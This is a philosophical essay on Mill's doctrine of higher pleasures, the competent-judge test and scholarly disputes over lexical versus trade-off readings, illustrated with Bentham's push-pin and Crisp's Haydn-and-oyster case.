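# Mill's higher pleasures and the competent-judge test: from people's welfare to the exercise of their faculties

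## Pleasure, welfare and human excellence: the background to Mill's distinction

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) was a British philosopher and political reformer who held that pleasures differ in kind as well as in amount, and that some kinds are worth more than others. He set out this view in a few paragraphs of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wrote that people who know both kinds of life prefer the one that employs their higher faculties, by which he meant intellect, feeling and imagination, and the moral sentiments, as opposed to bodily sensation. He took their preference to decide which pleasures are better. Critics attacked these paragraphs at once. Alexander Bain, Mill's friend and biographer, remarked in 1882 that they had drawn more attention than the rest of the book combined, as Vergara recalls in *Bentham and Mill on the “Quality” of Pleasures* (2011), and philosophers have argued about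 them ever since.

If Mill's doctrine is right, people who never exercise their higher faculties miss something that would have made their lives better for them, however content they are, and anyone who cares how well people's lives go has a reason to be concerned. If it is wrong, the complaint that a contented life can be wasted has to rest on something other than the interests of the person living it.

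Mill grew up among the Philosophical Radicals, a circle of reformers around Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) and Mill's father, James Mill. They were utilitarians, who judged actions and institutions by their effect on human happiness and counted everyone's happiness equally. Mill remained a utilitarian, but after a breakdown in his early twenties he came to think that his teachers had given too little importance to feeling and culture. His doctrine of higher pleasures amends Bentham's theory and is hard to understand without it.

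### Bentham's measure of pleasure

Bentham was a hedonist about happiness. He thought that only pleasure and freedom from pain make a person's life go well. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) he listed the circumstances that determine how much a pleasure is worth. For one person considering a single pleasure by itself, these are its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. For judging an act that produces the pleasure, Bentham added the pleasure's "fecundity", the chance that more pleasures will follow, and its "purity", the chance that pains will not. When several people are concerned, he added "extent", the number of people affected.

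These variables are not equally important. Certainty and nearness concern the prospect of a pleasure more than the pleasure itself, and Bentham conceded that fecundity and purity are, strictly speaking, properties of the act that produces the pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* accordingly identifies intensity, duration and extent as the variables that matter most.

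Bentham's procedure adds up the pleasures that an act brings each person affected, both immediately and later, subtracts the pains, and then sums the balances for everyone. Bentham gave no worked figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a game of push-pin, a children's game played by pushing pins across one another, gives a player pleasure of intensity 3 for two hours, which makes 6 units. An hour with a book of poems gives a reader pleasure of intensity 5, which makes 5 units. If lines from the poems come back to the reader on a walk the next day, for half an hour at intensity 4, they add 2 units, and the poems then produce more pleasure than the game gives one player. But push-pin takes two players, and if the opponent enjoys it as much, the game produces 12 units to the poems' 7.

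It makes no difference to this sum that one pastime is more mentally demanding than the other, because mental exercise counts only for the pleasure it brings, now or later. The calculation also requires that intensity comes in units, that these can be multiplied by hours, and that one player's unit equals another's. Bentham did not expect anyone to do the full calculation before every moral judgement. He asked only that people keep it in view, and thought their judgements would be more exact the more closely they followed it.

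Vergara argues that the usual picture of Bentham as caring only about the quantity of pleasure is unfair. Bentham avoided the word "quantity" in his chapter on measurement, and later explained that he preferred "value" because "quantity" would not properly cover everything that bears on what a pleasure is worth. He also listed the "quality" of a punishment, next to its magnitude, among the things to consider in setting penalties. This evidence is a useful correction about Bentham's vocabulary, and it shows that he noticed differences of kind between pains, and presumably between pleasures. But it does not show that he believed, as Mill did, that a difference of kind could make one pleasure worth more than another that was just as intense, lasting, certain and fruitful.

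### Push-pin and poetry

Bentham's best-known remark on this subject comes from *The Rationale of Reward* (Bentham, 1825), in a chapter about the arts and sciences and what governments should do for them. He wrote that the value of the arts of amusement is "exactly in proportion to the pleasure they yield", and that any other ranking of them is fanciful. "Prejudice apart, the game of push-pin is of equal value" with music and poetry, he argued, and if it gives more pleasure it is more valuable than either. He added in the game's favour that everybody can play it, while only a few people relish poetry and music, and that it is always innocent, whereas a poet works by stirring up passions and prejudices and always needs something false.

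Bentham attacked critics who set themselves up as judges of taste. He thought the essayist Joseph Addison had only robbed people of harmless fun by ridiculing acrostics, puppet shows and egg-shaped verses. Bentham wrote that a child building a house of cards is happier than Louis XIV was when building Versailles. He also defended the Russian minister Potemkin for playing solitaire, which he thought was a much better use of Potemkin's time than working up ferocious passions over the *Iliad*.

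Most readers know the remark from Mill's 1838 essay on Bentham, which reports him as having said that, "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry". Bentham did not write that sentence. Even his own wording reaches us indirectly, since the English text of *The Rationale of Reward* goes back to a French edition that Étienne Dumont published in 1811, drawing on Bentham's manuscripts of the 1770s. Mill's version is more cautious than the original because it adds the condition that the quantities of pleasure be equal. It also leaves out the context. Bentham was asking what the arts are worth to a society, as Vergara points out, so it mattered to him that everybody can play push-pin, whereas Mill was asking which pleasures are better for the person who has them.

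Mill's paraphrase misquotes Bentham but preserves the principle behind the passage, that a pastime is worth the pleasure it gives. Vergara argues that Bentham did not really hold push-pin to be as valuable to society as poetry, since he went on to credit the arts with drawing idle and warlike men away from war. Bentham did give the fine arts special credit for this, but he also said that all arts and sciences "without exception" do some good of this sort by filling time innocently, and his preference for solitaire over the *Iliad* hardly suggests that he thought poetry more valuable. Mill did not take the remark as contempt for the arts. Music was Bentham's favourite amusement all his life, and Mill thought Bentham would have said the same of the things he most admired.

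### A doctrine fit for swine

Many of Mill's contemporaries rejected utilitarianism because of this principle. They said that the view that life has no higher end than pleasure was "a doctrine worthy only of swine". Opponents of Epicurus, the Greek philosopher who made pleasure the end of life, had used the same insult in antiquity, and Mill wrote that German, French and English critics had taken it up again.

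Scholars usually trace the English version of the charge to the essayist Thomas Carlyle, who had been a friend of Mill's in earlier years. In *Latter-Day Pamphlets* (1850), Carlyle mocked what he called pig philosophy and listed "Pig Propositions", the first of which is that the universe is an immeasurable swine's trough. The attribution is reasonable but not certain. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, notes that Mill names nobody when he reports the charge and must have had other people in mind too. Mill does name Carlyle later in the same chapter of *Utilitarianism*, but in connection with a different complaint, that nobody has a right to be happy.

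Mill began with the answer that Epicurus's followers had given. They said that their accusers were the ones degrading human nature, because the charge was true only if human beings were capable of no pleasures except those of a pig. If that were so, the rule of life that is good enough for pigs would be good enough for people, and saying so would be no insult. This reply directs the charge back at the accusers, but it does not explain why a hedonist should rank distinctively human pleasures above the others.

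Bentham's followers argued that mental pleasures are better than bodily ones because they last longer, are safer and cost less. A glutton ruins his health and his finances, while a reader can go back to the same book for years. Saunders adds that people are less likely to tire of poetry than of push-pin and do not need a companion to enjoy it. Bentham's method can count all these advantages without being changed. Mill accepted them, writing that utilitarians had "fully proved their case" on these points.

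Mill nevertheless wanted what he called "higher ground", because the advantages that the Benthamites listed are, as he put it, circumstantial and do not belong to the intrinsic nature of the pleasures. If the bodily pleasure were free, harmless and as long-lasting as anyone likes, the Benthamite case for the mental one would disappear, even though neither pleasure need have changed as an experience. The argument also fails to meet the critics' complaint, since showing that poetry is cheaper than push-pin does not show that it is nobler.

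Mill accepted his critics' premise that some pleasures are better than others in themselves, and argued that a utilitarian can say so "with entire consistency". He thought it absurd to judge pleasure by quantity alone when people also consider quality in judging everything else. Saunders takes the main purpose of the doctrine to be showing that people who believe poetry is better than push-pin need not abandon utilitarianism. On this reading, Mill was not trying to prove to a sceptic that poetry is better, since he and his opponents agreed that it is. That seems right about the debate Mill was in, but it leaves him with less to say to a reader who sides with Bentham and sees no difference in quality to explain.

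Other philosophers doubted that a hedonist could make the concession. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that anyone who takes the quality of pleasures into account no longer believes that pleasure alone is good as an end. He reasoned that if the better pleasure is not the greater one, something besides pleasure must make it better. The obvious candidate is the use of the higher faculties itself.

### Theories of welfare and an unused talent

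Bentham held that what ultimately matters is how well lives go for those who live them, a view philosophers now call welfarism. He also held that only pleasure and freedom from pain make a life go well, which is hedonism. One can accept welfarism and reject hedonism, because welfarism does not specify what makes a life go well.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. They disagree with hedonists when people want something other than a feeling. If a woman wants her friends to be loyal, desire theorists think she gets what she wants only if they are loyal, whereas for hedonists it is enough that she enjoys believing they are. Since people can want things out of ignorance, as when a thirsty man reaches for a glass he does not know is poisoned, many desire theorists count only the desires that someone would have if well informed.

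The word "perfectionism" covers two views. Perfectionists about well-being hold that a person's own good consists, wholly or mainly, in developing and using characteristic human capacities, such as reasoning, imagination and friendship. Perfectionists about excellence hold that developing these capacities is good whether or not it benefits the person who develops them. Only the first view is compatible with welfarism, because perfectionists about excellence believe that something besides how well people's lives go matters for its own sake.

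Ellen, an imaginary woman, had a rare gift for mathematics at school but dropped the subject at sixteen without regret. Now, at fifty, she does easy work among people she likes, keeps a garden, sleeps well and has everything she wants. Her choice left nobody else worse off, because other people proved whatever theorems she might have proved. Without that condition the case would be too easy, because Bentham would count the loss to others under "extent", and Mill thought that a noble character makes other people happier whether or not it makes its owner happier.

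A Benthamite will compare the pleasure Ellen has had with the pleasure she would have had as a mathematician. If mathematics would have brought her more, giving it up was a loss, but only of pleasure, and enough extra pleasure from the garden would make up for it. If mathematics would have meant years of frustration and a few days of delight, she did well to stop.

A desire theorist who goes by Ellen's actual desires will find nothing missing. The answer is less clear for one who goes by informed desires, since it is not obvious what Ellen would want if she knew from experience what it is like to work out a difficult proof. She might wish she had carried on, or she might equally go back to her roses.

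A perfectionist about well-being holds that Ellen is worse off than she could have been, whatever her own opinion. Many of Bentham's critics would welcome that verdict, but the perfectionist must then explain how doing mathematics could be good *for Ellen* if she would neither enjoy it nor want it even when fully informed.

A perfectionist about excellence can avoid that difficulty. She can grant that Ellen's life has gone as well for Ellen as any life could and still think it a pity that such a gift was wasted, though on this account the waste is not a loss to Ellen.

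A welfarist cannot agree with her, because for a welfarist Ellen's unused talents matter in their own right only if her own life is worse for it. A welfarist who is also a hedonist, as Mill professed to be, has to show that it is worse without simply assuming that using one's faculties is good in itself. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill distinguished happiness from contentment, which for him meant only having one's desires satisfied, and he pointed out that those with the least capacity for enjoyment are the easiest to satisfy. On his view, then, Ellen's contentment is not enough to show that she has missed nothing, but it is not evidence that she has missed something either. This leaves open whether a welfarist can count her unused talents as a loss to her when she feels no loss herself.

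## What the competent-judge test says and how strong a preference it requires

Ellen cannot tell from her own experience whether she would have been better off as a mathematician, because she gave the subject up before she reached the parts that mathematicians love. Mill thought that people who have had both pleasures should answer such questions. In *Utilitarianism* he introduces the idea by asking what could make one pleasure more valuable than another, merely as a pleasure, apart from there being more of it. He says there is "but one possible answer", and then states two conditions in successive sentences.

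Under the milder condition, one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of those who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, "irrespective of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it". Under the stricter condition, people who know both pleasures well prefer one even though they know that it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other "which their nature is capable of". Mill thinks this justifies calling the preferred pleasure superior in quality, by so much that quantity hardly matters in comparison. Most of the scholarly dispute about the test is over how these two conditions are related.

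### Who judges, and what they compare

Mill's requirements for his judges become stricter over the chapter. At first they need only have experienced both pleasures, but a paragraph later they must be "equally acquainted with, and equally capable of appreciating and enjoying, both". In the same chapter, which a teaching anthology excerpts as *A Pig, a Fool, and Socrates*, he also wants them to have "habits of self-consciousness and self-observation". Having tried something is therefore not enough. A man who was bored through three operas has experienced opera, but he cannot say how its pleasure compares with that of dinner. A scholar who has never much enjoyed his food cannot make the comparison either.

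Roger Crisp (1997), in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, thinks judges must also have enjoyed each pleasure properly and to the right extent. Someone who likes reading Hegel only because it reminds them of a beautiful lecturer is not a competent judge of philosophy, and neither is someone who would read Hegel only if locked in a room with nothing else to do. Crisp admits Mill's text does not include this requirement. It is sensible but risky, because whoever decides what counts as enjoying philosophy properly will have some influence over the verdict.

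Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* (2010), compares the judges with the ideal critics in David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste". Hume's critics have good sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience in making comparisons, and freedom from prejudice. Mill's proviso about moral obligation serves part of the same purpose by excluding the preference of a person who reads improving books because he believes he ought to.

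By these standards, Ellen cannot judge between her life and the one she gave up, because she knows school algebra but not research. A mathematician who has never cared for gardens cannot judge between them either.

Mill begins by comparing "two pleasures", but most of his examples compare whole lives. He claims that competent judges markedly prefer "the manner of existence which employs their higher faculties". He says few people would agree to become a lower animal in exchange for all a beast's pleasures. No intelligent person would consent to be a fool, no educated person to be an ignoramus, and no person of feeling and conscience to be selfish and base, even if convinced that the fool, the dunce or the rascal was better satisfied with his lot. When Mill restates the test at the end of the passage, he includes both comparisons, asking which of two pleasures is more worth having or which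 of two "modes of existence" is more agreeable to the feelings.

The example of the person of conscience fits the test awkwardly, more so than those of the fool and the ignoramus. Mill wants the judges to consider only how agreeable a way of life is, setting aside its moral attributes and its consequences. A good person who refuses to become a scoundrel presumably has moral reasons, and it would be hard for her to know what she would have preferred without them.

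Crisp points out that Mill also fails to separate kinds of pleasure from particular occasions. If someone is deciding at six o'clock whether to read Hegel or have a gin and tonic, nobody has yet had either of those particular experiences. Judges can only report on earlier readings and drinks, and say which kind of pleasure they prefer.

### A decided preference and a final verdict

Mill requires a "decided" preference, which Saunders takes to mean a considered judgement and not simply a choice. If Mill had inferred preferences from choices, as economists often do, a man who picked poetry on Monday and push-pin on Tuesday would have shown that each is higher than the other. On Saunders's reading, a tired judge can choose push-pin and still judge poetry higher. Mill attributes many such choices to weakness of character.

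The judges' willingness to put up with discontent shows how firm their preference is, but it has a limit. Mill concedes that in extreme "cases of unhappiness" people may think they would exchange their lot for almost any other. He does not count this as a preference for the other life, since they would be taking a life they found undesirable in order to escape misery. So even the stricter condition requires only that the judges would not give up the pleasures of the intellect for any quantity of the lower pleasure, not that those pleasures outweigh every amount of pain.

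When the judges disagree, the majority decides. Crisp thinks this is reasonable because a majority of competent judges is more likely to be right than the minority. Saunders supports the same view with Condorcet's jury theorem, a result in probability theory. If three judges each have a 70 per cent chance of being right and decide independently, the majority will be right about 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 such judges will almost never be wrong. The calculation assumes that there is a correct answer and that the judges' errors are independent, which is doubtful if they had similar educations.

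Mill says that there can be "no appeal" from the judges' verdict, but he does not claim that they are infallible. Saunders compares them to a country's highest court, which can make mistakes that no other court can correct. Mill gives them the last word because, he says, there is "no other tribunal" even for the questions that Bentham asked. The only way to find out which of two pains is sharper is to ask people who have felt both. Bentham's calculation also depends on whether a certain pleasure is worth a certain pain, and only experienced people can judge that. Mill argues that Benthamites who trust experienced people about intensity should also trust them about differences in kind.

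This is a good reply to a Benthamite, but it makes the test harder to apply. If the same people's preferences settle both quantity and quality, an observer who sees them prefer poetry may not know whether they find it a better pleasure or only a more intense one. Saunders, who raises this difficulty, suggests that each person may be an infallible judge of the intensity of his own pleasures, whereas judging their quality takes cultivated faculties. That would separate the two questions, but Mill seems to have thought otherwise, since he says that intensity is also settled by "the general suffrage of those who are familiar with both".

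### Happiness and content

Mill distinguishes happiness from content, so the judges can choose a life with more discontent without choosing to be less happy. If they were choosing to be less happy, a hedonist could hardly call that life better. Mill says that content comes most easily to those who can enjoy least. He thinks a highly endowed being will find something lacking in any happiness the world offers, but can learn to live with that if it is at all bearable.

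Someone can be further from having all that he wants and still be happier. Suppose one man has four desires, all of them satisfied, and another has forty, of which thirty are satisfied. The first man is completely content. The second has ten frustrations, but he also has many more things to enjoy. These figures are only an illustration, since Mill does not measure happiness by counting desires.

The distinction shows only that the discontented person may be happier. Frustrated desires can hurt, and Mill admits that a being of higher faculties needs more to make him happy, can probably suffer more acutely, and can certainly suffer in more ways. He still holds that such a being is happier than an inferior one "in anything like equal circumstances". His evidence is that the judges, who know both the frustrations and the enjoyments, would not go back to a lower kind of life.

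This is the background to Mill's best-known sentence, that it is better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, and "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". If the fool or the pig disagrees, Mill adds, that is because "they only know their own side of the question", whereas the other party knows both. The fool's ignorance explains why his satisfaction carries no weight, but to show that Socrates is better off, Mill needs two further premises, that Socrates knows what the fool enjoys and that he still prefers his own life. Crisp defends the first by pointing out that human beings do most of what pigs do, including eating, drinking, sleeping and playing, so they have more idea of a pig's life than a pig has of theirs. Mill's pig is also a caricature, since real pigs, as Davies observes in *Rethinking ‘Higher’ and ‘Lower’ Pleasures*, can hardly be said to lack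 emotions or fellow feeling.

### The lexical and the trade-off readings

Many philosophers have taken Mill to mean that even the smallest amount of a higher pleasure is worth more than any amount of a lower one. They call such a ranking lexical because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. Millgram explains in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes* that a word beginning with "j" comes before any word beginning with "k", and later letters matter only when the earlier ones are the same. Similarly, someone who ranks poetry lexically above push-pin will consider the amount of push-pin only when two options contain equal amounts of poetry.

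The main evidence for this reading is the stricter condition, that judges would not give up the higher pleasure for "any quantity" of the lower. Its defenders also cite an 1854 diary entry in which Mill wrote that "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower". He set no limit on how much less or how much more, though people who write down a maxim often leave out the exceptions. Millgram adds a reason from Mill's politics. Mill believed that no amount of other goods could compensate people for the loss of their liberty, and in Millgram's view the doctrine of higher pleasures is the only part of Mill's philosophy that could justify ranking one good above any amount of others.

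In *Mill on Quality and Quantity* (2003), Christoph Schmidt-Petri argues that this reading gets Mill's inference backwards. On his interpretation, Mill claims that if people choose a pleasure when they could have had a larger quantity of another, the one they choose is of higher quality. Mill does not, on this view, claim that people will or should choose a pleasure of higher quality whatever the quantities. Similarly, if a runner wins a race after giving her rival a ten-metre start, we can conclude that she is the faster of the two, but not that she would win however large a start she gave.

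This led to a long exchange with Jonathan Riley, who holds that higher pleasures are infinitely superior to lower ones. Schmidt-Petri (2006), in *On an Interpretation of Mill’s Qualitative Utilitarianism*, replied that Riley's quotations from Mill do not support his reading when read in context. Saunders (2011), in *Reinterpreting the Form of Qualitative Hedonism Advanced by J.S. Mill*, disagreed with both, arguing that quality cannot be reduced to any quantity, finite or infinite. But he agreed with Schmidt-Petri that a pleasure can be of higher quality without outweighing every quantity of a lower one.

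On the trade-off reading, quality and quantity both contribute to the value of a pleasure, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. Saunders illustrates this with a drinker who cares only about wine and always takes the larger glass when the wine is the same. If he chooses 125 ml of one wine over 250 ml of another, he must think the first wine better, and by enough to make up for the smaller glass. He might well still prefer a whole bottle of the second wine to a thimbleful of the first. Saunders allows that some pleasures may be so good that no amount of certain others could match them, since the stricter condition describes such a case, but he denies that every difference in quality is so great.

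Saunders's best evidence is Mill's statement later in the same chapter that the judges' preference supplies both the test of quality and "the rule for measuring it against quantity". There would be little to measure if quality always took priority. The phrase does not quite rule out the lexical reading, since a rule could put quality first and use quantity only to break ties, but it would be odd to describe such a rule as "measuring" one against the other.

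### What the passage establishes

Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, takes a position between these two. He accepts that superiority in quality requires the stricter condition, which Schmidt-Petri and Saunders deny, but argues that even this condition does not amount to a lexical ranking.

He starts from Mill's remark that there is only one possible answer to what makes a pleasure better in quality. If only one condition will do, a pleasure that fails to meet it cannot be superior in quality. So it is not enough to say, with Schmidt-Petri, that Mill merely gave a case in which we may infer higher quality. But we cannot tell from the remark which of the two conditions Mill meant. Riley had argued that the milder condition alone cannot be the answer, because people might find a pleasure more desirable simply because there is more of it. Dale Miller,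 another Mill scholar, replied that Mill had already set differences of amount aside when he posed the question.

Beaumont sides with Riley and takes the second of Mill's sentences to correct the first. Mill had complained that Bentham's later style was hard to read because Bentham could not bear to say slightly too much in one sentence and correct it in the next, as ordinary writers do. Beaumont suggests that Mill does this himself here. Beaumont adds that in the 1854 diary entry the claim about more and less comes before the appeal to people acquainted with both, so the order of the sentences in the published text does not make the milder condition the main one.

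Riley and Beaumont disagree about how much the stricter condition demands. Riley took the quantity of which the judges' "nature is capable" to mean any finite quantity. Beaumont objects that no judge could experience every finite quantity of a pleasure, because judges have finite lives. He concludes that the passage shows at most that the smallest amount of the higher pleasure is worth more than a whole lifetime of the lower, which he calls the Lifetime Interpretation. It implies that a human life with very little mental pleasure is better than one contented pig's life, but not that it is better than a million such pig lives combined. Beaumont does not deny that Mill held the lexical view, but he thinks the evidence for it must come from elsewhere in Mill's writings.

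The point about lifetimes is persuasive, since Riley has to disregard the words with which Mill limited his claim. The argument for the stricter condition is weaker. Mill had asked what makes a pleasure more valuable "except its being greater in amount", so Miller has good grounds for thinking that Mill meant the milder condition to apply to equal amounts. Mill's next sentence could then describe an especially large difference in quality. Beaumont also cites a letter of 1865 in which Mill, then a candidate for Parliament, wrote that reading Plato in Avignon was "an infinitely pleasanter mode of spending May" than listening to speeches in the House of Commons. This evidence is not conclusive either because, as Beaumont admits, Mill may have been exaggerating.

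### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp's thought experiment shows how much the choice between these readings matters. An angel offers a soul waiting in heaven either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will have success, friends, travel and the pleasure of writing great music, and will die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only a mild sensual pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel will make its life as long as the soul likes. The oyster will never get bored, and its pleasure will not fade with repetition.

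Crisp gives no figures, so suppose that Haydn enjoys 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster 1. Over his 77 years, Haydn's total is 77,000 units. If only quantity matters, an oyster that lives for more than 77,000 years has the better life, and a soul who agrees with Bentham should choose it.

Suppose that quality also counts, and that each unit of Haydn's pleasure is worth 100 of the oyster's. Haydn's life is then worth 7.7 million, and the oyster needs 7.7 million years to equal it. A larger weight would mean a longer wait, but for any finite weight the angel can offer a long enough life. On the lexical reading the oyster's pleasure never catches up, because no amount of it can equal even one unit of Haydn's, so Haydn is the right choice however long a life the angel offers. Crisp notes that the claim that quality matters is therefore different from the claim that no quantity of the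 lower pleasure can match the higher, and that Mill conflated the two.

Saunders nevertheless thinks the trade-off reading solves the problem, since someone who cares about quality can prefer Haydn's smaller amount of better pleasure. This holds if the oyster lives between 77,000 and 7.7 million years. For longer lives, he can say that Mill spoke only of quantities of pleasure that the judges' nature is capable of, and no human is capable of that much. But no human is capable of 77,000 years of pleasure either, and if only natural lifespans count, Bentham also prefers Haydn. Beaumont's Lifetime Interpretation likewise leaves the angel's offer undecided, because the offer exceeds anything a human judge could experience.

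A hedonist can also rule out the oyster without ranking the pleasures lexically. Crisp describes Mill as holding that no amount of a lower pleasure can be more valuable than some finite amount of a higher one, and this finite amount need not be small. Suppose that each year of the oyster's pleasure adds less value to its life than the year before, even though every year feels the same. If a life of *t* years is worth 50,000 × *t* / (*t* + 50,000), the first year is worth almost exactly 1 unit, but the total can never reach 50,000, so the oyster can never match the 77,000 units of Haydn's life. It would, however, match a single year of Haydn's life, worth 1,000 units, after about 1,020 years. A hedonist who accepts this view has to explain why a year of pleasure should be worth less to the oyster than an earlier year that felt the same.

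The view that there is a strict break between kinds of pleasure also faces difficulties. Crisp imagines a scale of experiences from the lowest bodily pleasure to the highest intellectual one, with only a small difference between each and the next. If no amount of the lowest can match the highest, then somewhere on the scale a small change must make an infinite difference to value, and it is hard to see why it should. Davies adds that people who would refuse an oyster's life of any length may be unable to grasp very large numbers. These objections do not prove that one should choose the oyster's life, but they give reason not to rest the whole doctrine on so strange a case.

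### The objection that a lexical ranking would make life austere

The strict ranking that places Haydn's life above the oyster's has unwelcome results in everyday decisions. Crisp considers what would happen if he always followed the judges' advice. Since they hold that no amount of gin drinking is worth any amount of philosophy, he should read philosophy for as long as he can enjoy it properly, and have a gin and tonic only when he is too tired for anything better. Saunders adds that if philosophy is a higher pleasure than poetry, the ranking would require giving up poetry as well. Most people would not want such a life, including many who know both pleasures as well as Mill could ask.

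A defender of the lexical reading can reply that people who never relax read badly, so gin helps them enjoy the higher pleasures. Crisp grants that the occasional drink may be the best way to go on appreciating Hegel, but he still finds this view too cerebral, because it allows the drink only for the sake of the philosophy. He prefers to test the ranking with a choice between reading all of Jane Austen and a mixture, which is reading all of her except *Northanger Abbey* while also enjoying a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure. It seems quite rational to choose the mixture, and if it is, the lexical ranking of single pleasures is false.

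One can then give up the lexical ranking, as Saunders does, or keep a strong ranking and apply it only to whole lives. Crisp takes the second option and finds it plausible that in most cases a dissatisfied human life is better than a satisfied pig's life, however long or intense the pig's pleasures are. Beaumont develops this idea using Mill's phrase "mode of existence", which he takes to mean the experience over time of having and using a certain set of capacities. People take pleasure in particular things, such as books and desserts, but they can take a broader pleasure in the life that contains them. Beaumont suggests that Mill's rankings of quality apply to this broader pleasure.

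If so, a person who puts down a novel to eat a dessert is not choosing a lower pleasure over a higher one in the sense that matters, because she is living a human life either way. She may want more pleasure, or more variety. She would face the choice Mill had in mind only if someone offered her a life full of desserts in which she could no longer read. But Beaumont adds that a person who habitually chooses the dessert may in time lose the capacity to enjoy the novel.

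This fits Mill's examples, almost all of which concern becoming a different sort of creature. It is harder to reconcile with his remark that people under temptation "postpone" the higher pleasures to the lower, which seems to be about choices on particular occasions. Beaumont answers that Mill sometimes called activities higher or lower because of the kind of life they belong to or lead to.

Davies reaches a similar view from ordinary choices. Someone who stays at home with a takeaway and the television instead of going out with friends can still be a competent judge. But Davies thinks competent judges would refuse to give up their capacity for mental pleasure altogether in return for any amount of bodily pleasure. This fits Mill's wording, since "resign" more naturally means giving up a pleasure for good than having a little less of it.

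But Davies also finds that he would not give up his capacity for bodily pleasure for any amount of mental pleasure. He illustrates this with an imagined robot that has a rich mental life but no bodily enjoyment. If most judges agreed with him, their refusal to become pigs would show that mental pleasures are irreplaceable, but not that they are higher, because the judges would also refuse to become the robot. To rank the two, Mill needs the judges to say which capacity they would keep if they had to lose one.

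### How strong a preference the claim about unused faculties needs

Mill does not need a lexical ranking to show that people lose something by leaving their higher faculties unused. Suppose that mathematics would have brought Ellen 300 units of pleasure a year, while her garden and her easy job bring her 500. By quantity alone, she chose well. If competent judges would count the pleasure of mathematics double, it would have been worth 600, and she is worse off than she could have been, although she has everything she wants. If they would count it only one and a half times, it would have been worth 450, which is less than she has now. On the trade-off reading, her unused gift can be a loss to her, but whether she is worse off overall depends on how strongly the judges prefer mathematics.

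A critic of contented lives may want to make the stronger claim that no amount of contentment could make up for the loss. The trade-off reading supports this claim only if the difference in quality is very great. The Lifetime Interpretation would support it, because nobody has more than a lifetime of gardening to weigh against the mathematics. A fully lexical ranking would add only claims about oysters and multitudes of pigs. If it applied to single pleasures, it would also imply that the mathematician was wrong to spend any hour at dinner when she could have been enjoying a proof.

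The stronger claim is most plausible when it concerns whole ways of life, but then it may not apply to Ellen. She has friends, works and plans a garden, so she uses her feelings, her imagination and much of her intellect. She is neither Mill's fool nor his pig, so the judges' refusal to become either is no evidence that she should have kept up her mathematics. That refusal counts against the lives of people who use hardly any of their higher faculties or have lost the capacity to use them. To show that Ellen is worse off for losing one gift, Mill would need judges who have enjoyed both advanced mathematics and a life like hers, and who prefer the mathematics by enough to outweigh any extra pleasure she has had from her roses.

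## Whether the judges' preference makes a life better or only shows that it is

Suppose Mill finds people who have enjoyed both advanced mathematics and a life like Ellen's, and nearly all of them strongly prefer the mathematics. They may prefer it because it is the better life, and their preference is then evidence that it is better, as a doctor's diagnosis is evidence that a patient is ill. Or their preference may be what makes it the better life, as a parliament's vote makes a bill law.

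Mill's test can be read in two ways. On the evidential reading, the judges' preference is only evidence that one pleasure is better than another, so the judges could be wrong. On the constitutive reading, their preference makes the pleasure better. If there are many judges and they agree, Ellen should draw the same conclusion on either reading. The readings lead to different conclusions when the judges are divided, and differ even more when there are no judges.

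### What Mill's wording supports

Taken literally, Mill's opening sentence favours the constitutive reading, because he answers the question of "what makes one pleasure more valuable than another" with the preference of experienced people. In notes for students, a lecturer at Pomona College grants that Mill says this but is unsure what he means, since one would expect a pleasure's higher quality to make it more valuable. Mill also writes that the preferred pleasure is the more desirable one, not that it probably is, and that the majority's judgement "must be admitted as final".

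Elsewhere in the passage, Mill writes as if the judges were reporting a fact. When they would not give up one pleasure for any quantity of another, he says "we are justified in ascribing" a superior quality to the first, as if drawing a conclusion from evidence. He also refers to the "intrinsic superiority" of the higher pleasures, and he thinks that people who give in to temptation know they are choosing the lesser good. Saunders, who favours the evidential reading, concedes that Mill's talk of judges "deciding" between pleasures fits either view. To decide can mean to determine what is already true, as when a jury decides whether the accused committed the crime, or to make something true, as when a judge decides the sentence.

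Mill's comparison of the judges with people who have felt two pains is better evidence that their preference only shows which life is better. If most people who have had both a burn and a toothache say the burn hurts more, their agreement doesn't make it hurt more. But Mill also relied on experienced people to say whether a pleasure is worth a pain. He believed that pain and pleasure differ in kind, so it is less clear what fact they would be reporting.

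His rule that the majority decides is also easier to understand on the evidential reading. Imagine 101 judges, of whom 51 prefer poetry and 50 prefer push-pin. If two poetry lovers die, push-pin has a majority of 50 to 49. On the evidential reading, the evidence was never strong and now points slightly the other way. On the constitutive reading, if only living judges count, poetry becomes the worse pleasure for everyone when the second poetry lover dies.

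### Millgram's argument and Miller's reply

One interpreter Saunders cites, Millgram, takes the constitutive reading seriously in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility* (2000). Millgram argues that Mill's utilitarianism is closely tied to instrumentalism, the view that practical reasoning consists only in finding means to what one already wants. An instrumentalist cannot easily treat a preference for poetry as a correct perception of its value, because he thinks reasoning cannot tell people what to want for its own sake. If he still wants to call some things more desirable than others, the obvious course is to let people's preferences settle which things are. Millgram does not recommend this position. He thinks Mill's argument for the principle of utility is tight but deeply incoherent, and he traces the incoherence to instrumentalism.

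Dale Miller replied in *On Millgram on Mill* (2004) that Mill was not an instrumentalist. If Miller is right, the constitutive reading loses an important support from outside the passage, but Mill's phrase about what "makes" a pleasure more valuable still needs explaining. In *Mill's Utopian Utilitarianism*, Miller thinks that although Mill appears to be explaining what he means by quality, he is really claiming that the preferences of competent judges are the only available evidence of objective differences in quality. Miller compares this with a later chapter of *Utilitarianism*, in which Mill says that the sole evidence that happiness is desirable is that people desire it.

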